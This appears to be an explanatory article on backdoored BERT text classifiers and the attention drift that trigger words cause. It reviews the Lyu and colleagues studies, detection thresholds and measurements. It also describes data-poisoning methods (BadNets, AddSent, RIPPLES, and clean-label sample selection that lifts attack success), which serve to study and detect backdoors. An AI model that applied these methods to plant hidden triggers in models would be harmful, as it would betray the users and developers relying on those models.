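# How trigger words capture attention in backdoored BERT-style text classifiers

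## Attention in BERT classifiers and how a backdoor is planted

A text classifier assigns a label to text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Many classifiers start from BERT, a language model that has learned general features of English from a large body of unlabelled text. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further, on labelled examples for their own task. A backdoor is a hidden rule in a classifier. An attacker picks a trigger, which may be a character, a word, a phrase or a text pattern, and arranges the training so that the model gives the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears and behaves normally otherwise. BERT's attention heads are the components that set how much each word draws on every other word. Since 2022, researchers have reported that some heads in backdoored models shift attention from the rest of the sentence to the trigger.

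### From a sentence to a label

BERT first splits the text into tokens. Most words become one token, but some become several. It then adds the token [CLS] at the front and [SEP] at the end. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, called the Transformer.

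Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that token. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for that pair. With the queries stacked in a matrix Q and the keys in a matrix K, the head computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Without the division by √d, large scores would push the softmax into a region where training has almost no gradient to work with. The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total for its row, so every row of A holds positive numbers that sum to 1. The entry in row i and column j is the attention weight that token i gives token j. The head's output for token i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight in row i.

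The layer joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by one more matrix and adds the result to the vectors that came in. This addition, called the residual connection, carries each token's incoming vector forward whatever the heads output. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, with its own residual connection, and the result passes to the next layer.

After the last layer, the classifier usually takes the final vector of [CLS] as its representation of the whole text. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, followed this practice and fine-tuned all the weights together. [CLS] starts out as the same vector in every input, and the feed-forward network handles one position at a time, so the words of a review can reach [CLS] only through attention. A trigger that changes the label of such a classifier therefore has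 to act through attention somewhere, and finding some attention to it is expected. How much weight the trigger gets, and from how many tokens, still needs explaining.

### How one token can win every row

If all the scores in a row are equal for the eight tokens "[CLS] entirely brilliant acting by the cast [SEP]", each token gets a weight of 1/8, or 0.125. If only the score of "entirely" rises by 4, its weight becomes 54.6/(54.6 + 7), or about 0.89, since e⁴ is about 54.6. The other seven tokens get about 0.016 each, so a modest lead in score gives one token most of the weight. Longer texts require a larger lead. Among 128 tokens, a lead of 4 would give a weight of only 0.30, and it would take a lead of about 6.9 to reach 0.89.

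For "entirely" to get most of the attention in all eight rows, not just this one, its key has to score well against every query. The queries differ, but they may share a component. The query of token i can then be written as c + rᵢ, where c is the shared component and rᵢ is specific to that token. Before the division by √d, the score of a trigger with key k is k·c + k·rᵢ, and the first term is the same in every row. If training turns the trigger's key towards c, the trigger's whole column of A rises. The head then sends nearly the same vector to every token, including [CLS], which is roughly 0.89 of the trigger's value vector plus a small remainder.

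Attention weights alone do not determine the label. The trigger's value vector must also carry information that later layers can turn into the attacker's label, while the residual connection and the other heads still supply information from the rest of the sentence.

### Where attention rests in a clean BERT

Attention heads often give most of their weight to a single token. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to [SEP]. Since [SEP] occurs twice in a segment, an even spread would have given it about 1/64. Heads in the early layers favoured [CLS] instead, and heads in the deepest layers favoured full stops and commas.

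Other heads had more recognisable functions. Four put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next token. One head in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy. In the last layer, attention from [CLS] was broad, with an entropy of 3.89 nats, equal to that of an even spread over about 49 tokens.

Clark and colleagues suggested that [SEP] receives so much attention, despite having no meaning, because heads attend to it when their function does not apply. They called this a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. In the direct-object head, for example, words other than nouns mostly attended to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues doubted that [SEP] might instead collect a summary of the segment for other heads to use, because it gave more than 90% of its own attention to itself and the other [SEP], and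 so gathered almost nothing.

They also tested the idea by computing how strongly the model's training loss responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, small changes in that attention barely affect the loss. This supports the no-op interpretation but doesn't prove it, because a gradient describes only small changes and the loss came from BERT's original word-guessing task, not classification.

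*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, reports that the special tokens have a smaller share when one measures the size of the weighted vector each token contributes instead of its attention weight. A large weight on a short vector contributes little. The survey also reports that [CLS] and [SEP] still receive a lot of attention after fine-tuning, by an amount that depends on the task. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022), however, found very little attention on either token when the input was program code instead of ordinary text.

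A large attention weight alone is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. A smaller weight on a trigger may decide the label even though a weight of 0.89 on [SEP] may change nothing. A useful measurement has to compare the same head with and without the trigger, and backdoored models with clean ones.

### Poisoning the training data

*A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a short, admiring review that opens with "Brilliant over-acting by Lesley Ann Warren". The paper's backdoored model labels the review positive. When "Entirely" is added to the front, the model labels it negative, although to a human reader the extra word, if anything, strengthens the praise.

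The attacker plants the backdoor through the training data. They insert the trigger into some training examples, change the labels of those examples to the target label, and train the model on them together with the ordinary examples. The usual classification loss applies to both groups, so the training procedure doesn't need to change. In the poisoned examples, the label contradicts the rest of the text, so the trigger is the only reliable clue to the label, and a model that learns to use it reduces its error. The ordinary examples preserve the model's behaviour on text without the trigger.

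Three quantities describe the result, and Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, give recent formal definitions of them:

- The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger.
- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that the model labels correctly.
- For the attack success rate (ASR), one takes the test examples whose true label differs from the target, inserts the trigger into each, and counts the share that the model now assigns to the target label.

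Without the restriction in the last definition, a review that was already negative would count as a success for an attacker who wants "negative". Even with it, a clean model does not score zero. In the 2020 experiments of Kurita and colleagues, a clean BERT gave the target label to 4.2% of the sentences containing trigger words, presumably through ordinary mistakes.

In the 2022 study by Lyu and colleagues, the backdoored models' average ASR ranged from 96.8% on IMDB film reviews to 100% on Amazon product reviews. A user would notice little difference on clean text. Clean accuracy on IMDB was 90.3% for the backdoored models and 91.0% for the clean models, and on the other three datasets the two groups differed by less than a tenth of a point. The study describes its BERT as having 8 heads in each of 12 layers, 96 in all, but names the standard base model, for which Clark and colleagues counted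 144. This discrepancy affects any count of heads.

The procedure above is dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker relabels the samples. Anyone who inspects the data may notice glowing reviews labeled negative. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker inserts the trigger only into examples that already have the target label, so an inspector finds no wrong labels. However, the model learns a weaker association between the trigger and the target label, because the rest of the text in each poisoned sample already accounts for its label and the trigger adds little.

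### Inserted words and inserted sentences

BadNets, the word-insertion attack that later studies use most often, takes its name from work on images. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a road-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. They noted that an attacker would ideally add a second network to recognise the trigger. Since the user usually fixes the architecture, the attacker has to fit that recogniser into the weights of the existing network. In research on text, BadNets now means inserting a rare word such as "cf" into part of the training data and then training as usual.

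RIPPLES, the attack of Kurita and colleagues, poisons the pre-trained weights themselves, so that the backdoor survives when a victim downloads them and fine-tunes on clean data. It uses two devices:

- A penalty applies whenever the gradient that installs the backdoor and the gradient of the expected fine-tuning point in opposite directions, since fine-tuning would then undo the backdoor.
- Before training, the attacker replaces the trigger word's input vector with the average vector of ten words that go with the target label, such as "great" for positive sentiment.

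Rare triggers help a backdoor survive fine-tuning, because fine-tuning barely changes the vectors of words that rarely appear in its data. In one test, the attacker had only IMDB reviews and the victim fine-tuned on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2), a set of single sentences from film reviews. Plain poisoning flipped the classifier's label for 14.5% of the negative sentences, while RIPPLES flipped it for all of them. When the attacker used Yelp or Amazon reviews instead, plain poisoning also reached 100%, so the advantage of RIPPLES depended a good deal on the attacker's data.

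AddSent inserts a whole sentence. It goes back to Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, who suggested triggers such as "I watched this 3D movie last weekend". Their target was an LSTM, an older type of network that processes words in order. With 10,000 training reviews, their shortest trigger reached an ASR of 57.5% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and 96.8% at 2%. A trigger about three times as long already reached 95.5% at 1%. Clean accuracy stayed within about one point of the clean model's 84.5%. In BERT a sentence trigger covers many columns of A, so a study of its attention has to add up the weights on all its tokens. (Some later attacks use a grammatical form or a writing style as the trigger, and insert no fixed words at all.)

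In *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tried these attacks on BERT with both kinds of labelling. The table shows their baseline results alongside Kirci and Gursoy's results from poisoning randomly chosen examples.

| Study and data | Poisoning rate | Labels | ASR, inserted word | ASR, inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues (2023), SST-2 | 1% | dirty | 0.999 | 0.998 |
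| Lyu and colleagues (2023), SST-2 | 1% | clean | 0.218 | 0.576 |
| Kirci and Gursoy (2025), SST-2 | 2% | clean | 0.931 | 0.763 |
| Kirci and Gursoy (2025), IMDB | 2% | clean | 0.065 | 0.100 |
| Kirci and Gursoy (2025), hate speech | 2% | clean | 0.964 | 0.000 |

With dirty labels, poisoning one example in a hundred was enough for an almost perfect attack. With clean labels, the results varied widely. Both triggers failed on the long IMDB reviews, which average 234 words, compared with about 19 in SST-2. The zero in the last row may be there because training went wrong. Clean accuracy in that run was 0.860, compared with 0.904 for the clean model, and several other runs with no successful attack had the same 0.860.

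Kirci and Gursoy also used the usual explanation of why clean-label attacks are weak to design a stronger one. They trained a separate model on the attacker's copy of the data, then poisoned the target-class examples that this model rated least likely to belong to that class. The text of such examples is a poor predictor of their label, so the trigger is more useful for predicting it. On IMDB, the ASR of the inserted word rose from 0.065 to 0.939 at the same poisoning rate. The poisoning rate alone is therefore not enough to establish that a model has learned the backdoor, and a study of attention should check the ASR before treating a model as backdoored.

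## The 2022 finding that triggers draw attention to themselves

Lyu and colleagues reported this finding in 2022 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They trained over a thousand BERT sentiment classifiers, about half of them with a backdoor, and compared the attention heads before and after adding a trigger to the sentence. In most of the backdoored models, some heads that had concentrated on an ordinary token switched to the trigger. Far fewer clean models showed this change, though the share depends a good deal on how one defines it.

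### A test for a head's focus

A program needs a fixed rule for deciding when a head "concentrates" on something. The rule that Lyu and colleagues chose starts from the attention matrix A of one head for a sentence of n tokens, in which row i holds the weights that token i gives to all the tokens. In each row, one finds the column with the largest weight. The head has a focus on token t in this sentence if

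(number of rows whose largest weight is in column t) / n > α

where α is a threshold that the researcher sets. A head that meets this condition in more than β sentences of a fixed test set counts as a focus head. The study then sorts focus heads by the token they focus on:

- A semantic head focuses on a strongly positive or negative word, such as "brilliant". A published list of opinion words decides which words qualify.
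- A separator head focuses on [CLS], [SEP], a comma or a full stop.
- A non-semantic head focuses on any other token, such as "acting".

Attention drift occurs when someone inserts the trigger and the focus of such a head moves from its ordinary token to the trigger.

Suppose that in the nine tokens "[CLS] brilliant acting by the whole cast . [SEP]", six of a head's nine rows have their largest weight on "brilliant". The share is 6/9, or 0.67, which is above α = 0.6, so the head has a semantic focus. If "entirely" is then inserted before "brilliant" and seven of the ten rows have their largest weight on "entirely", the share is 0.7, again above 0.6, and the focus has drifted to the trigger. With β = 5, the head counts only if this happens in at least five more sentences.

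The test counts the rows in which the trigger gets the most weight, regardless of how large that weight is. In the ten-token sentence, the trigger could get 0.12 in seven rows, where the other nine tokens get just under 0.10 each, and 0.05 in the other three. The head would pass even though the trigger's average weight, 0.099, is slightly below an even share. A head that gave the trigger 0.45 and [SEP] 0.50 in every row would fail. Drift in this sense therefore needs a separate measurement of how much attention moved.

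The thresholds vary by head type and dataset. For IMDB, Yelp and Amazon, the study set α to 0.6 for semantic and separator heads and 0.5 for non-semantic heads. For SST-2, it set α to 0.3 for all three types. On all four datasets, β was 5 for semantic and non-semantic heads and 36 for separator heads. The study describes a test set of 40 positive and 40 negative IMDB sentences for its detector. If the attention analysis used the same 80 sentences, a separator head had to pass in nearly half of them and a semantic head in only six.

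At α = 0.5 or above, only one token per sentence can be the focus. At 0.3, the setting for SST-2, the trigger in the ten-token example can qualify with just four rows, and [SEP] could also qualify with five others. "Focus" is therefore a weaker property on SST-2 than on the other datasets. Lyu and colleagues attribute the lower setting to SST-2's short sentences, although the test already divides by sentence length. More importantly, they varied α and β and report that the gap between backdoored and clean models persisted over a wide range of values.

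### Training 1,375 classifiers

The study covered 900 models for IMDB, 200 each for SST-2 and Yelp, and 75 for Amazon. Half of the models for each dataset were clean, except for Amazon, where 39 of the 75 were. About a third of the backdoored models had a single character as the trigger, a third had a word, and a third had a phrase of two or three words. The researchers chose the triggers at random from 1,450 neutral words and characters, so that the triggers themselves would not express sentiment. They also varied the learning rate and the dropout rate, which is the share of a network's units switched off at random during training.

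Lyu and colleagues adapted their training code from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's version planted the backdoor only in the small classifier on top of BERT, and they changed it to train BERT's own layers on the poisoned data as well. Without this change, they would have found no difference in attention, because a BERT with fixed weights computes the same attention whether or not the classifier above it has a backdoor. The finding therefore concerns backdoors trained into BERT itself.

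For this part of the work, the researchers knew each model's real trigger and inserted it. They counted a model as showing drift if at least one head of the given type drifted.

| Models with at least one drifting head (backdoored / clean) | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic head | 79% / 10% | 74% / 16% | 82% / 5% | 81% / 8% |
| Separator head | 86% / 1% | 80% / 1% | 93% / 1% | 89% / 0% |
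| Non-semantic head | 81% / 18% | 81% / 28% | 89% / 12% | 91% / 28% |

The difference is large in every cell, and with 450 IMDB models in each group it cannot be a sampling accident. Separator heads distinguish the two groups best. Part of that advantage may come from β, since stray drift in six sentences was enough for a clean model to count under "semantic" but apparently not under "separator". The heads may also really differ. If a head attends to [SEP] because its function does not apply to the sentence, as Clark and colleagues proposed in 2019, an arbitrary neutral word is unlikely to draw its attention away, but a word it has been trained to respond to would.

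Non-semantic heads drift in up to 28% of clean models. The neutral words used as triggers may partly explain this. Words such as "entirely" and "completely", which appear in the study's examples, carry no sentiment alone but strengthen the adjective that follows, so attending to them can help even a clean classifier judge sentiment.

### How many heads drift

On clean text, a backdoored model had between 63 and 85 focus heads of all three types combined, depending on the dataset. Most were separator heads, as expected given how much attention [SEP] receives in an ordinary BERT.

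| Average per backdoored model (focus heads / drifting heads) | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 7.04 / 4.92 | 7.16 / 5.70 | 4.36 / 3.44 | 4.13 / 3.55 |
| Separator | 47.34 / 13.91 | 69.80 / 12.58 | 49.97 / 16.20 | 51.19 / 13.78 |
| Non-semantic | 10.06 / 7.04 | 8.00 / 6.67 | 8.79 / 7.13 | 7.67 / 5.93 |

Between 70% and 86% of the semantic heads drifted, as did a similar share of the non-semantic heads. Only 18% to 32% of the separator heads drifted, and those were in the last few layers. Separator heads are so numerous, though, that they still made up about half or more of all drifting heads. Each model had between 23 and 27 drifting heads in total. That may be a slight overcount, since a head could be counted twice if it focused on an opinion word in some sentences and on [SEP] in others.

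The response to the trigger is spread across a couple of dozen places in the model, which suggests that ordinary poisoning doesn't build one dedicated trigger detector. The training procedure doesn't require the model to use a particular head or any attention pattern.

### How much attention moves

Lyu and colleagues used entropy to check whether attention became more concentrated. The entropy of row i is

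−Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ln Aᵢⱼ

and averaging it over the rows gives one number for the head. With ten tokens, an even spread has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If one token gets 0.7 and the other nine share the rest equally, the entropy falls to 1.27. In the drifting heads, average entropy fell after the trigger went in, for every dataset and every type of head. Such a fall does not follow automatically from the definition of drift. These heads already had a focus on the clean sentence, so the focus could have moved to the trigger with the same spread of weights. The lower entropy indicates that the trigger holds attention more tightly than the earlier focus did. Entropy gives no information about which token gains, however, and only the row test connects the change to the trigger.

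The study also reports the average weight that drifting heads place on the trigger. In the backdoored IMDB models it was 0.52 for semantic heads, 0.67 for separator heads and 0.39 for non-semantic heads. Separator heads reached 0.76 on Yelp, and non-semantic heads only 0.19 on SST-2. The averages for clean models lie between 0.00 and 0.05, which makes the contrast look greater than it is, because the averages cover all models in a group and a clean model with no drifting head presumably counted as zero. Only 10% of the clean IMDB models had a drifting semantic head, so an overall average of 0.02 would mean a weight of about 0.2 in those models. The same correction raises the backdoored figure from 0.52 to 0.66. A drifting head would then give the trigger roughly three times as much weight in a backdoored model as in a clean one.

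### Attention attribution

A large weight may have little influence on the label, as the [SEP] heads of an ordinary BERT show. To estimate influence, the study borrowed attention attribution, a method that Hao and colleagues published in 2021. For a head with attention matrix A, the scores are

Attr(A) = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(sA)/∂A ds

Here F is the model's output for a label, as a function of this head's attention matrix A, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The calculation scales A by a factor s that rises from 0, where the head passes on nothing, to 1, where it works normally. The derivative at each value of s measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each attention weight. The integral averages these responses, and multiplying by A converts them into a contribution for each pair of tokens. These contributions add up to the change in output between s = 0 and s = 1.

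The averaging deals with saturation. Suppose the output depends on a single weight a through F(a) = 1 − e^(−10a), and a is 0.7. Raising a from 0 to 0.7 takes the output from 0 to 0.999, but the gradient at 0.7 is only about 0.009, so the gradient alone would make the weight look unimportant. Attribution recovers the full 0.999 because it includes the early steps, where the gradient was large. A backdoored model is plausibly saturated when it already assigns the attacker's label a probability near 1.

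In Lyu and colleagues' example, the high attribution values for the clean review are mainly for attention to "brilliant". After "entirely" is inserted, they are mainly for attention to "entirely". The attribution matrix also has fewer large entries than the attention matrix, so much of a head's attention has little effect. In backdoored models, the average attribution of attention to the trigger in drifting heads ranged from 0.05 (non-semantic heads on SST-2) to 0.27 (semantic heads on Amazon). In clean models, the average was 0.02 or less and presumably includes the same zeros as the average for the attention weights.

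Heads that gave the trigger more weight did not always have higher attribution. On Amazon, drifting separator heads gave the trigger more weight than semantic heads did (0.68 against 0.51) but had lower attribution (0.22 against 0.27). On IMDB, the two types had the same attribution, 0.14, despite weights of 0.67 and 0.52. A head that moves from an opinion word to the trigger may be more directly connected to the sentiment label, though the study did not test this.

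Lyu and colleagues conclude from the attribution scores that drift is the most effective way to change the model's output, which goes further than the evidence. The published averages cover only heads that had already passed the drift test, and they don't compare drift with other routes by which a trigger might act, such as the residual connection or the feed-forward networks. The scores also depend on scaling attention matrices towards zero, so the rows no longer sum to 1, which never happens when the model is in use. The researchers also switched heads off, which is a more direct test.

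### The simpler test of August 2022

The drift test requires a head to have a focus on both the clean and the poisoned version of a sentence, and it requires a list of opinion words. In their August 2022 preprint, *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues called this cumbersome and removed both requirements. They count a head as hijacking if more than a share α of its rows have their largest weight on the trigger in more than β poisoned samples, regardless of what the head did on the clean versions. The ten-token example, with seven rows on the trigger, passes the preprint's α threshold of 0.4 for IMDB even if the head had no focus on the clean sentence.

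On IMDB, 91.87% of the backdoored models and 7.78% of the clean ones had at least one hijacking head. The shares were 92% and 3% on Yelp, and 75% and 10% on SST-2. The groups differed even more in the number of hijacking heads, which averaged 13.22 in backdoored IMDB models and 0.17 in clean ones. Among IMDB models with at least one, the averages were about 14 and 2, so clean models that show the pattern tend to show it in very few heads.

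The SST-2 result suggests that a backdoor can work without this pattern. The attack success rate of these models averaged 99.99%, so practically all of them had a working backdoor, yet a quarter had no hijacking head. In those models, the trigger may act through heads that give it substantial weight, but not the largest weight in enough rows to count as hijacking, or its influence may not depend on concentrated attention at all.

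The preprint cannot count as a replication of the earlier study because it almost certainly used the same classifiers. The numbers of models for the three text datasets are the same, and the attack success rates and accuracies agree to the second decimal. Yet some of the results are hard to reconcile. A head that drifts to the trigger in more than 36 sentences should also pass a hijacking test that requires more than 5, since α is 0.3 in both, so every SST-2 model with a drifting separator head should also have a hijacking head. But the first study found drifting separator heads in 80% of the backdoored SST-2 models, and the preprint found hijacking heads in only 75%. Perhaps the test sentences changed, or perhaps the threshold of 36 applied to the focus on clean sentences and the drift itself had to occur in fewer; the published definitions do not make this clear.

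As a control, the preprint by Lyu and colleagues also tested a random word that was not the trigger, measuring the average distance between tokens and the tokens they attend to. In backdoored models, this distance rose sharply with the real trigger but stayed at its normal level with the random word. The change in attention is therefore a response to the particular trigger rather than to any odd word in the sentence.

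They also ran the test on image classifiers built from the same kind of layers, which treat small patches of a picture as tokens. For photographs of objects, 99.33% of the backdoored models and 17.67% of the clean ones had hijacking heads, but for handwritten digits, 64.33% of the clean models had them too. A small pattern stamped on a plain background may attract attention simply because it stands out. Hijacking heads were much less common in clean text classifiers, but the digit models show that they can arise without poisoned data.

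### Average weight on the trigger, measured in 2023

Both tests from 2022 give only a yes-or-no result for each attention head. In their 2023 paper on attention-enhancing attacks, Lyu and colleagues instead reported how much attention weight tokens receive in BERT sentiment classifiers with an ordinary backdoor. For token j, they averaged column j of the attention matrix, (1/n) Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ. They merged triggers of several tokens into one token.

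| Average attention weight received | Clean, all heads | Backdoored, all heads | Clean, top 1% of heads | Backdoored, top 1% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in clean samples | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Trigger in poisoned samples | 0.042 | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.890 |
| Other tokens in poisoned samples | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

The first row of the table, over all heads, gives a baseline but no information about the models. Every row of an attention matrix sums to 1, so the average over all columns is 1/n for a sentence of n tokens, whatever the head does, and 0.04 implies sentences of about 25 tokens. In a clean model the trigger word gets 0.042, almost exactly an even share. In a backdoored model it gets 0.125, about three times as much, and each of the other tokens gets slightly less.

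The standard deviation around that average of 0.125 is 0.172, so heads differ greatly. If one head in ten gave the trigger 0.89 and the rest gave it 0.04, the average would still be 0.125, but the standard deviation would be about 0.26. Because the actual standard deviation is smaller, many heads must fall in between, with a moderate increase that a yes-or-no test could miss.

For the top 1%, the researchers must have ranked the heads separately for each row of the table. A head that gives 0.890 of its attention to the trigger has only 0.110 left for all the other tokens, which could not then average 0.077 each in a sentence of ordinary length. Selecting the highest values raises the result for any model, so the 0.210 in clean models is a better comparison than the 0.042. The gap between 0.890 and 0.210 is still the clearest sign in these studies that a few heads in a backdoored model attend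 to almost nothing except the trigger.

### Drift in clean models

*Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (Wang, 2024), a student course project at Hofstra University, reports a much higher rate of drift in clean models. The project examined 94 clean and 95 backdoored IMDB classifiers. On clean sentences, 88 of the clean models and 89 of the backdoored ones had semantic heads. Inserting a trigger at the start of the sentence made at least one of these heads redirect its attention to the trigger in 80 of the 89 backdoored models (90%) and 45 of the 88 clean models (51%).

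That is five times the 10% that Lyu and colleagues reported for clean IMDB models. Wang defines redirection as affecting "the majority" of tokens and gives no values for α or β, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from a looser test. The difference between 51% and 90% is well beyond chance (chi-square = 32), but it is far too small to identify a backdoored model by the presence of one redirected semantic head.

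The strength of the redirection separates the groups better. In the backdoored models that showed it, the focus moved in 91% of the test sentences and the trigger got an average weight of 0.693, compared with 31% and 0.206 in the clean models. Separator heads again divided the groups most sharply, redirecting attention in 89 of 95 backdoored models and 2 of 94 clean ones. When Wang required both a majority of tokens and a large weight on the trigger, no clean model met both criteria. The share of backdoored models that did is uncertain, because the report gives it as both 93.68% and 90 out of 95, which is 94.7%.

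These results agree with the 2022 study on everything except the rate in clean models, but they may not be independent of it. Both projects used NIST's code, a test set of 40 positive and 40 negative sentences, the same list of opinion words and the same example words. The weights of 0.693 and 0.206 are also close to the 0.66 and 0.2 obtained by correcting the 2022 averages for models without drift. The results also come from a course report that has not been peer reviewed. The report has some value as a warning about clean models, because its figure for them goes against the main claim, but less as confirmation that backdoored models drift.

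The rest of the evidence here comes from one research group and one task. The first study covered only sentiment analysis. In 2023, Lyu and colleagues also attacked classifiers for toxic language and news topics, but they measured the natural concentration of attention only on sentiment. Sentiment is a special case in that a single opinion word often decides the label of a review. Heads that focus on individual words are therefore useful even without a backdoor, and a trigger can take over that existing pattern. A classifier that has to combine evidence from the whole text might have fewer such heads.

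### Eight heads per layer or twelve

The 2022 study gives 8 heads per layer, but the standard BERT-base has 12. The number 8 also appears in the August preprint by Lyu and colleagues, the report by Wang, and Lyu's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, which reprints the original study with its figures unchanged. When Lyu and colleagues varied the number of heads in their 2023 attack, they went up to 12, which fits the standard model.

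The number could be correct in at least two ways. The analysis may have recorded only 8 of the 12 heads in each layer. The head counts would then be too low, and some models without a recorded drift may have had one in an unrecorded head. Or the software may have divided BERT differently. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, which split evenly into 12 heads of 64 or 8 heads of 96, and the same weight matrices fit both arrangements. A division into 8 would not match the heads that BERT learned in pre-training, and fine-tuning would have had to correct for the mismatch. The models' accuracy of 90% to 97% on clean text doesn't rule this out.

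The comparison between backdoored and clean models holds in either case, because both groups went through the same procedure. Claims about the share of heads are less certain, because the roughly 26 drifting heads in an IMDB model are 27% of 96 heads but 18% of 144. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing what happened to the missing four heads in each layer.

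## Where in the network the drift appears and how it spreads

Most of the roughly two dozen drifting heads in a backdoored BERT are in the last three of its twelve layers. Lyu and colleagues found this pattern in 2022 by counting the drifting heads in each layer, both in their IMDB models and in their models for the other three datasets. These counts don't establish that a backdoored model recognises its trigger late.

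### Heads per layer

On clean text, most semantic and non-semantic focus heads were in the last three layers, so the test had little chance of finding these two types drifting in earlier layers. Separator heads provide better evidence, because they occurred in all twelve layers and only those in the final few drifted. The earlier ones stayed focused on [SEP] or another separator after the trigger was inserted.

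Nearly all the heads in the late layers must drift. IMDB models had 25.9 drifting heads on average, but three layers of 8 heads have only 24 in total, so some heads must have been counted under two types, or a few must have drifted in lower layers. If each layer had 12 heads, as in the standard model, the last three would have 36, and at most 72% of them would have drifted.

The simpler hijacking test of August 2022 doesn't require a head to have a focus on the clean sentence, and Lyu and colleagues again found most of the heads that passed it in the deeper layers. The drift definition alone therefore doesn't explain why these heads appear late. However, both tests count rows of the attention matrix, so a head in which only [CLS] and two neighbouring words shift their attention to the trigger would fail either test in a sentence of ordinary length. The tests could therefore miss early heads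 of this kind.

From these counts, Lyu and colleagues inferred that the late separator heads matter more for the prediction. Counts alone can't establish this, so they also removed heads layer by layer. A high count may even be misleading in the last layer. If the classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector, only the [CLS] row in layer 12 can affect the label, and a head can pass the drift test there without any change in that row's attention.

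### Attention distance

The average attention distance in the August preprint doesn't depend on any threshold. Lyu and colleagues took the distance between each pair of tokens, weighted it by the attention between them, and averaged the result. For text, where tokens lie on a line, the distance for one head and one sentence is presumably

D = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ |i − j|

In a sentence of ten tokens, the average distance between a token and the tokens it attends to is about 0.9 for a head that attends to the previous token, 3.3 for a head that spreads its attention evenly, and 3.7 for a head that puts all its weight on a trigger in second place.

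The control with a random word matters because any insertion lengthens the sentence and slightly changes the distances. In backdoored models, only the real trigger raised D sharply. In clean models, neither the trigger nor the random word did. In the IMDB models, the rise appeared in all layers and was largest in the deep ones. The other four datasets, two text and two image, showed a similar pattern.

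Lyu and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that backdoored models take in more "global" information. The rise is at least as consistent with the models taking in less of it, since a token that puts most of its attention on one distant word takes in less of the rest of the input.

The measure also can't identify which token gains the attention. In the ten-token sentence, a head with all its weight on the final [SEP] has a D of 4.5, the highest value that a single focus can produce. If that head moves its attention to the trigger, D falls or stays the same. Separator heads make up about half or more of the drifting heads, but this means they can't explain the rise in D. The rise must come from heads that attended to nearer or more central tokens on clean text, and some of these may be heads that neither focus test would count. Together with the rise in the early layers, this suggests that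 the response to the trigger extends beyond the late heads in the counts.

### From the trigger to [CLS]

The structure of BERT allows the trigger to reach the classifier in the following way:

1. A head in which many tokens attend to the trigger copies the trigger's value vector into each of them.
2. The residual connection keeps that contribution there unless a later layer cancels it.
3. The next layer computes its queries, keys and values from the altered vectors. A head that attends to "acting" now also picks up some of the trigger's contribution.
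4. [CLS] receives the contribution both from the trigger itself and from the other tokens that carry it. The classifier then works from the final [CLS] vector.

The third step could also explain why the focus becomes so strong in late layers. When an early head adds nearly the same vector to every token, the next layer's queries share a larger component, so one key can more easily score high in every row. A modest response in one layer could therefore produce a strong focus a few layers later.

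This account is an inference, because the two 2022 studies measured attention separately in each layer and did not follow the trigger's contribution from one layer to the next. The architecture allows the trigger's effect to travel through other tokens, but these measurements don't determine how much of it does.

### An illustration with attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to estimate how much of each input word a token contains after several layers. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads of a layer into one attention matrix W. With the residual connection, the layer turns the token vectors V into V + WV. Rescaling so that each row sums to 1 gives

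A = 0.5W + 0.5I

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every token as it is. Each token thus keeps half of its own content and takes the other half from the tokens it attends to. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers gives each input word's estimated share in each token.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that the trigger attends only to itself and that every other token gives it a weight of 0.6 in each of three layers. If the trigger's share of [CLS] before a layer is s, its share afterwards is

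0.5s + 0.5(0.6 + 0.4s)

The first term is what [CLS] keeps. Inside the brackets, 0.6 comes directly from the trigger, and 0.4s comes from tokens that already carry some of the trigger's signal.

| Trigger's share of [CLS] | Kept from before | Directly from the trigger | Through other tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 0% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| After layer 2 | 15% | 30% | 6% | 51% |
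| After layer 3 | 25.5% | 30% | 10.2% | 66% |

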